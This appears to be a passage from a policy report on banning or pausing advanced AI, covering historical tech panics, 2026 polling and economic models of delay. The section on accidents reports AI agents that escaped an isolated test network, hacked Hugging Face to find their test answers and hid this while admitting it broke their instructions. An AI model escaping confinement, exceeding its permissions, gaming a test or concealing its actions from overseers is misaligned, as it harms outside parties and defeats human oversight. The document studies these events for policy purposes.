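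Dickinson's examples do not all support this equally well. The Catholic Church first called printing a "divine art". After the Reformation it required approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books, and the English Crown licensed printers and had some offenders mutilated. Rulers passed these harsh laws to protect themselves, without any public agreement that printing was harmful. In 1899 a writer in the Brooklyn Daily Eagle warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion", which would leave millions of people thinking "in little broken thoughts", but Dickinson cites no law that followed. Comic books are a better example. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile crime, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid legislation. Carol Tilley, a scholar of library science, examined Wertham's papers in 2012 and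 found that he had altered some of his evidence.

Elevators are the only one of these cases where widespread fear of a machine led directly to laws about it. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by having the rope cut while he stood on the platform. In 1857 a department store installed a passenger elevator, then removed it because customers would not use it. Legislatures then regulated elevators in great detail. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating one that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, and New York barred women from operating them before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

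Some of these rules were silly, but ropes did break and people died, and Dickinson accepts that the fear was partly a response to "genuine risk". Statutes of the time also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are hard to object to. Leaded petrol is missing from his history because it does not fit the pattern. A few doctors warned of the danger, but the government declined to legislate, and the harm continued for half a century.

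| Case | Who was alarmed | Was the danger real? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Church and Crown | Mainly to their own authority | Licensing and censorship |
| Magazines, 1899 | A newspaper writer | No good evidence | No known law |
| Comic books, 1954 | A psychiatrist, then senators | Very weak evidence | A code the industry wrote for itself |
| Elevators | Newspapers and the public | Yes | Safety laws, some useful and some absurd |
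| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Some doctors | Yes | No federal ban for decades |

People were alarmed by small dangers and calm about large ones, so a legislator can learn little from public alarm about AI. The harm that would follow from legislating needlessly, or from failing to legislate against a real danger, matters more. Because of Wertham, children had duller comics for a generation, which was a real loss, but one that publishers could reverse. Dickinson would rely mostly on courts, which adapt old principles as cases arise, and he shows convincingly that they can handle a chatbot that libels a mayor. But courts act only after someone has been hurt, so they cannot help with a harm that leaves nobody able to sue. Dickinson concedes that new technology sometimes needs new law. His warning is most useful for the ordinary agents that companies sell now, because a court can put their mistakes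 right.

### What Americans agree about

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Depending on the question, between 55% and 77% of people thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt as strongly about competing with China.

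More Americans worry about harm from AI than want its development stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the same poll, only 12% wanted companies to stop AI development, while 43% wanted them to slow it down and 37% to keep the present pace. A week later, Quinnipiac University pollsters found that 30% wanted a stop. They asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered a stop only "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS question covered all AI research and development and set no condition.

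The alternatives a poll offers make an even larger difference. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which amounts to a moratorium. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports another poll, by the progressive firm Data for Progress, which asked about the bill to ban superintelligence without pairing it with an alternative.

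| Poll in 2026 | Options | Chose to stop or ban |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September | Stop, slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the pace or move faster | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
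| Data for Progress, September | For or against the bill | 68% |

An advocate can therefore truthfully put voter support for a ban at about two-thirds, and an opponent at about one in eight. The June figures suggest why. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety standards. These voters would probably tolerate a ban if Congress did nothing else, but might stop supporting it as soon as a company offered credible safeguards. Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. It was 57% if the alternative had no AI rules and 38% if it came with safeguards.

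The most widely shared view is that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In the June survey, 82% of voters agreed with this. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, so the true figure is probably lower. But an earlier survey that let people choose among several positions also found majority support for restrictions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe, or ever, including 30% who said never. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published the results. Its page *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* adds that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe and 73%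 wanted slow, heavily regulated development, so many people evidently wanted both.

The same survey comes closest to measuring opinion on autonomous AI. It defined "expert-level" AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled professionals. 56% of respondents said such systems should never be built, or not until they were safe, while 17% wanted companies to carry on as usual or faster. Yet 75% expected somebody to build them, and 67% expected somebody to build superhuman AI. Much of the public seems to accept the delay argument's prediction that such AI will be built, and to want a law anyway.

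Concern about AI also competes with voters' other concerns. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may not quite believe it, or may not think politicians can do anything about it. In either case, they are unlikely to punish a senator for voting against a ban, while AI companies will hold a vote for the ban against a senator.

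### Disagreement abroad and among experts

A ban that binds rivals needs support in other countries, and opinion there varies widely. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In an earlier Ipsos survey, cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese figure may not reflect national opinion, because online surveys in China reach mostly educated city dwellers, and people there may be careful about criticising a national priority.

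These differences in public opinion may matter less than they seem to. China regulated chatbots before the United States did, even though its public was much keener on them. A one-party state can impose a ban without majority support, so agreement among a few dozen officials in Beijing may matter more than public opinion. Those officials have publicly called American warnings fearmongering.

Experts disagree as well. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or higher, although most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and researchers who worry about the risk may have been more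 willing to respond. People close to the technology are also divided. In the Bryson Gillette survey, adults who knew most about what AI could do were the most worried about extinction, but 52% of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow the disagreement about AI risk, as it should if the dispute is about facts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and debating, but neither group changed its estimates much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The gap was far smaller over a thousand years, a period in which both groups thought a very bad outcome from AI quite possible.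 Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed, with the sceptics expecting slow progress that would give people time to adapt. AI has advanced very quickly since then, which weakens the sceptics' main reason for calm, though fast progress does not by itself show that the systems will be uncontrollable.

Governments have acted on divided expert opinion before. A legislature needs experts to agree only that the chance of a catastrophe is too high to ignore, not that a catastrophe is likely. By that standard, the researchers in Grace's survey were closer to agreement than their estimates suggest, since even a 5% chance is far more than any regulator would accept from a power station.

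### The elections of November 2026

AI was a new issue in the 2026 US midterm elections. A week before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI. Candidates mostly talked about other things, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among them.

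Republicans and Democrats agreed more about data centres than about superintelligence. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic candidates for president were avoiding Senator Sanders's call to pause AI. Meanwhile, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one.

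Sunstein calls this sort of alliance, in which people support the same rule for different reasons, an incompletely theorised agreement. A farmer who wants cheaper electricity and a researcher who fears extinction can both vote to stop a data centre. They don't need to agree about harm to support such a law, and since frontier training depends on data centres, it might slow AI as a side effect. But the alliance is fragile, because the researcher loses the farmer's support if the company builds its own power station and the farmer's bills stop rising.

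Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But industry-funded campaign groups did badly, those that favour AI safety did well, and Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely. Any such legislation would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. So even if a clear majority of voters want AI to slow down and elect a Congress that might agree, there may still be no law before 2029.

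### Whether accidents create agreement

People on both sides often assume that a serious accident would settle the argument. A fairly serious one happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable, unreleased research model as agents on an isolated network, with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability. The agents found they could communicate through a program the company used for storing software. They then used an unknown flaw in that program to reach the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than a thousand. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and they tried to hide what they were doing while acknowledging to one another that it was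 against their instructions.

Autonomous systems had escaped confinement and attacked an outside company in pursuit of a goal, which was close to what supporters of a ban had warned about. The attack changed what some influential people said. Sanders cited it when he announced his bill, and Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown.

Public opinion hardly moved after the attack. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said AI was advancing too fast in a May Economist/YouGov poll. In October, after the attack and further intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta, the figure was again 71%. The October result covers only registered voters, so the two samples may not match exactly, but a large shift would have shown. Opinion had already been growing more negative before the attack. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely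 to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in late winter to 68% in the summer, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

An accident did lead to a law in the case of American drug regulation. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had broken no safety rule, because none existed. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the bill the next year, and companies then had to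 show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

In 1937 children had died, nobody disputed the cause, and the remedy was obvious. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and people could draw opposite lessons from it. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, treats it as a sign of how dangerous AI has become at hacking. OpenAI said the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the agents, and it promised stronger isolation and closer monitoring. A reader who accepts that account could see the attack as a laboratory accident with an engineering solution. Sanders thought it showed the companies were losing control.

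A worse accident might well produce the agreement that this one did not. Ordinary agents are the most likely cause, because thousands of organisations use them and they can do damage without ending the world. Waiting for a persuasive accident is a poor plan for superintelligence, because the first one might leave nobody able to legislate. The drug law passed quickly in 1938 partly because somebody had spent five years drafting it. Congress will probably take up whatever AI bill is ready when an accident happens, so the faults in its definitions are worth fixing beforehand, while few people are paying attention.

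## What a delay is worth

If a ban on autonomous AI could only delay it, the ban would still be worthwhile unless the delay did more harm than good. Vaccines and seat belts only postpone death, but they are still worth having. Barnett and colleagues, who would rather speed up automation, argue that delaying it would deprive people of cures and wealth. This is a better objection to a ban than the claim that autonomous AI is inevitable.

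The value of a delay depends on what the law delays. If a ban kept Harrow's purchasing agent out of hospitals for three years, patients would avoid three years of its mistakes and hospitals would pay three more years of clerks' wages. Delaying superintelligence could prevent or cause many millions of deaths, and most of the published work is about this kind of delay.

### What time could buy and what it could cost

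Supporters of a delay most often want time for safety research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Nobody has measured how much protection a year of this work provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) shows how much the value of a delay depends on it. Gan models a company whose AI can already automate software engineering and, if developed at full speed, would surpass top human experts at nearly everything 18 months later. Following an illustration by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during those months.

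A regulator in this model promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and to delay development by no more than a year, which gives the company 30 months. Without further safety work, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate, that takes about 17 months even with all the company's computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

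Gan also distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running the models that already exist. A pause in training removes only the first danger, and only while the pause lasts. Companies that spent the pause serving customers and neglected safety would gain much less from it.

A delay could also give governments time to hire experts and prepare inspections. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that good security features for chips were two to five years away, so a delay of that length might make a later agreement much easier to verify. Voters would have more time to decide what risks they accept. Researchers might also learn that the danger is smaller or larger than they had feared, which would be useful even if they made no progress in reducing it.

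During a delay, however, people would go on dying of diseases that better AI might have cured, and would stay poorer than they could have been. A less careful rival might take the lead, which could make a catastrophe more likely. If the law let established companies keep running their best models but stopped newcomers from training any, it would protect those companies from competition. Inspectors would need access to data centres and code, and a government might keep such powers after the reason for them had gone.

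### A calculation for people now alive

Suppose superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half the present total, in a population of 8 billion. A year's delay then costs

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375% of people

Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 10% to 9.6%, for example, would be enough. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of the people who die while waiting would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. The years of trials that new treatments need make little difference, because delaying the start by a year also delays every later step by a year.

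This explains why people who disagree about the risk also disagree about delay. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate put the risk at 0.12%. Even if a year's delay removed that risk entirely, it would not justify losing 0.375% of the population. The worried group put the risk at 20%, and at that level a year's delay is justified if safety work removes about a fiftieth of the risk.

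Each further year of delay will probably reduce the risk of extinction by less than the year before, because less risk remains and researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and each year of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the reduction in percentage points shrinks every year.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Fall in the first year | How long waiting pays | Risk at that point |
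|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | Not at all | 20% |
| 10% | 2 points | 16 years | 3.7% |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 years | 0.6% |
| 90% | 18 points | 2 years | 0.2% |

The longest delays are worthwhile when safety research is moderately effective, because waiting is useless if the research hardly works and a long wait is unnecessary if it works very well.

Some harms of a ban don't grow with its length. Suppose that creating the enforcement system brings a 1% chance of a lasting tyranny, and that people would consider this half as bad as extinction. Any delay would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by an extra 0.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. For a one-year delay, the required reduction would more than double, from 0.375 points to 0.875, while for a ten-year delay it would rise from 3.75 points to 4.25. The risk of tyranny is therefore a stronger reason to reject a short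 ban than a long one, unless that risk grows with time.

### Life-years and future generations

Counting deaths gives a ninety-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. If AI gave the people it saved an average of ten more years each, a year's delay would lose 300 million life-years. Extinction would lose about 320 billion, because the average person has around 40 years left, so the threshold would fall to about 0.09 points. But if AI could stop ageing, a ninety-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as many years as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.375 points. If AI also prevented nearly all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.8 points. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger for people who expect AI to end ageing than for people who expect only better cancer drugs.

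Counting future generations makes the threshold far lower. If humanity's survival would allow 800 billion more people to live, then 30 million deaths are less than 0.004% of everyone at stake. A delay would only postpone the future lives that extinction would prevent.

However, some other disaster could kill everyone during the delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, such as those from engineered organisms, so postponing it prolongs them. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to reduce the overall risk. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting would keep reducing the overall risk for about 28 years. Binder (2021), in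 *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Concern for future people supports a longer delay than concern for the living alone, but not necessarily an endless one.

### Bostrom's model of the best date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something.

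His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years if it succeeds. The second figure comes from holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult in a rich country. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

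Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The table gives some of his results.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
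| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These waits depend on how people value the extra years. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. If, in addition, each extra year of life matters somewhat less to them than the one before, it is 1.1 years.

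The assumed death rate matters even more. To give people 40 years on average, Bostrom has one in 40 of them die each year, which would be 200 million deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day makes about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people have decades left because few die soon, and the cost of a short delay depends on how many die during it. His formula sets the best moment to launch at the point where the risk has fallen to

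(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. With a death rate of 2.5%, this is about 19%, so a starting risk of 20% has hardly any way to fall. With the actual rate of 0.8%, it is about 6%, and the best wait grows from 8 months to about eleven years, or slightly less as the population ages. The model favours haste much less strongly than its published figures suggest.

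A more elaborate version lets safety research speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom assumes they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If such a system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause before deploying it widely.

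This advice favours a moratorium on deployment over one on research. It also assumes that developers can keep a finished superintelligence confined while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and they included a research model that OpenAI had not yet deployed. A system may therefore become dangerous before the point at which Bostrom would pause.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had stressed in earlier work. He also thinks that most people would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit added that living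 people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter, and that a more complete view might include them as one part. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the waiting times are not a recommendation, and the paper itself denies that they support any particular policy. They do show that a long delay would harm people who are old or ill, which supporters of a ban rarely take into account.

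### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction economic growth is worth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI as long as

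growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life, in years of consumption

If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side is 5, which is less than the 6 on the right, so society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the left side is 10, and society should continue until the right side rises to 10. The right side rises because, as people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a risk-aversion parameter.

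| Risk aversion | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", so the table is useful for its pattern, not as a forecast. A small change in assumptions shortens the gamble from 40 years to a brief period, or rules it out entirely.

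In a second model, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. With risk aversion of 2, it should accept a risk of death of up to 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because very rich people gain little from more money. But if the AI also halves death rates, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit for the same 10% growth rises to 29%.

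The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests much more on medicine than on wealth. A ban that leaves AI for drug discovery legal would postpone fewer of the benefits that could justify the risk, though it would still postpone any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

Jones's model assumes that the risk stays the same however long society waits. Jones acknowledges that safety research might reduce it, and that a delay might then be best. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. A coding error made the original results miss some of the best choices, and the version corrected in August 2025 recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes a similar approach and reaches the firmer conclusion that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under assumptions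 that favour taking risks.

### The overhang objection

Some critics argue that a pause could make AI more dangerous. If companies stop training frontier models but keep buying chips and finding better methods, they build up an overhang, a stock of unused capacity. When the pause ends, they can use all of it at once, and AI may advance suddenly. Society would also have missed the chance to get used to the models in between.

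Gan's equations give an idea of the size of this effect. They assume that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. If companies pause for a year but keep adding chips, then restart with the usual share of their computing power on research, they begin at twice the former speed. The time between automated software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts falls from 18 months to about 11, so the year's pause delays that AI by only about five months. People would also have less time to notice trouble at each stage.

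The objection is weaker if the law also limits chips or research. A moratorium on large data centres would leave fewer new chips waiting to be used, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into more efficient training. A training ban would also reduce demand for chips, although companies would still want them to serve customers. An industry that stops may also lose skilled people, as American reactor builders did during their decades-long halt.

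Legislators can also control the pace of development after a pause. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late can develop AI at the originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the freed three-eighths for safety. The chips that pile up during a pause are dangerous if companies may use them as they like, but helpful if a rule keeps development at the old pace.

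The overhang is therefore most dangerous after a short pause that covers only training, ends on a fixed date and sets no limit on what follows. Companies know when such a pause will end and can prepare. A longer pause could be worse if, by its end, people could train dangerous models on home computers, because the authorities could not then control how training resumed.

An overhang also makes cheating easier while the pause lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have both paused, with one about six months behind the other. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six. Each country would then have less time to respond to a violation, so inspections would have to improve. In Gan's example, an agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring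 costs half as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### When a moratorium should end

In the earlier example, where safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, delay saves more lives than it loses in each of the first 16 years, after which the reverse is true. If deaths and population stayed constant, after about 53 years a ban would have lost more lives in total than it had saved, and living people would have been better off with no delay. A permanent ban makes most sense to people who think the risk will never fall enough, or who object to superintelligence even if it is safe.

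A moratorium can end sooner if it has a workable exit condition. The October 2025 statement lacks one, since nobody has the authority to declare its conditions met. The temporary pause in S. 5493 ends when a new department has its staff and rules. Congress can easily check whether that has happened, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A test of the AI systems would be more relevant but much harder to write. Bostrom thinks a law permitting superintelligence once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts anyone could specify the standards precisely.

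His model of testing illustrates the problem. It assumes that a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. The table shows how often systems would pass three tests in a row.

| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of passing three tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 80% | Less than 1% |

Such tests would expose a terrible system but would often fail to separate a fairly dangerous system from one twice as dangerous. They are still useful because, unlike a fixed date, they allow the pause to be lengthened or shortened depending on the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years because some systems do well early.

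Uncertainty can make even a short moratorium valuable. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 40% risk of extinction, and a year of study would show which. Launching now would kill 20.5% of people on average, while the loss from waiting a year is 0.375%. People could then launch if the risk is 1% and keep waiting if it is 40%. The delay is well worth it even if nobody makes AI any safer, provided the study is reliable and governments act on the result.

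Governments might still fail to end a moratorium when they should. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed cure have reason to put off ending it, and Bostrom warns that a brief pause could become a permanent ban. Congress could reduce this danger by naming the body that decides when to end the moratorium, setting the tests for that decision in advance, and requiring a new vote every few years. The inspectors' special powers could expire with the moratorium unless Congress voted to keep them. Congress would also have to choose whether the moratorium continues or lapses if the evidence is unclear at the time of a vote. Continuing it would protect against catastrophe but could let a ban persist through neglect.

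### Preparing to regulate later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on learning to regulate well. It rejects both a ban and a moratorium. It assumes that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to prepare.

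Their programme includes reports from AI companies to the government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much higher pay for technical experts in public service. They think this would hardly slow innovation. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also think that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the public expense many times over.

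They also want regulators to be able to update definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind R1. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass another bill.

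Winter and Bullock oppose stricter laws partly because governments have been bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made irrelevant. They also expect research to continue in authoritarian states, and point out that advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. When in doubt, they rely on the long-run benefits that new technologies have usually brought society. This is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because people can only observe a history in which no technology has killed everyone.

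| | Permanent ban | Moratorium with an exit condition | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it buy time? | Yes, while it holds | Yes, while it holds | Not by itself |
| If AI proves safe | People lose the benefits until repeal | The benefits arrive late | People lose very little |
| If AI proves dangerous | The law is already in force | The law is already in force | Government must act in time |
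| Likeliest mistake | Lasting too long | Ending too early or too late | Starting too late |

Preparation gives up the least of the three if the danger turns out to be small, but AI development continues while governments prepare. Winter and Bullock warn that a government that starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. A government that already has the capacity could also be too late if it waits for unmistakable evidence before legislating.

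The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock suggest, which take effect only when a specified event happens, would help. Congress could pass a moratorium now that would begin if, for example, a model finished a set AI research project without human help. This would do little harm if the event never happened and would save the time needed to pass a law if it did. Someone would have to run the test on every frontier model, including those that companies keep for their own use, so the rule would depend on the reporting and testing that Winter and Bullock recommend.

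Winter and Bullock do not propose wider emergency powers, because they believe the US government has already misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, and they worry about giving any government more control over very capable AI. An if-then moratorium would avoid some of this risk, because Congress would decide beforehand what officials may stop and when. But officials could use it only against dangers that somebody had foreseen, and Winter and Bullock favor waiting mainly because they think nobody can foresee those dangers well.
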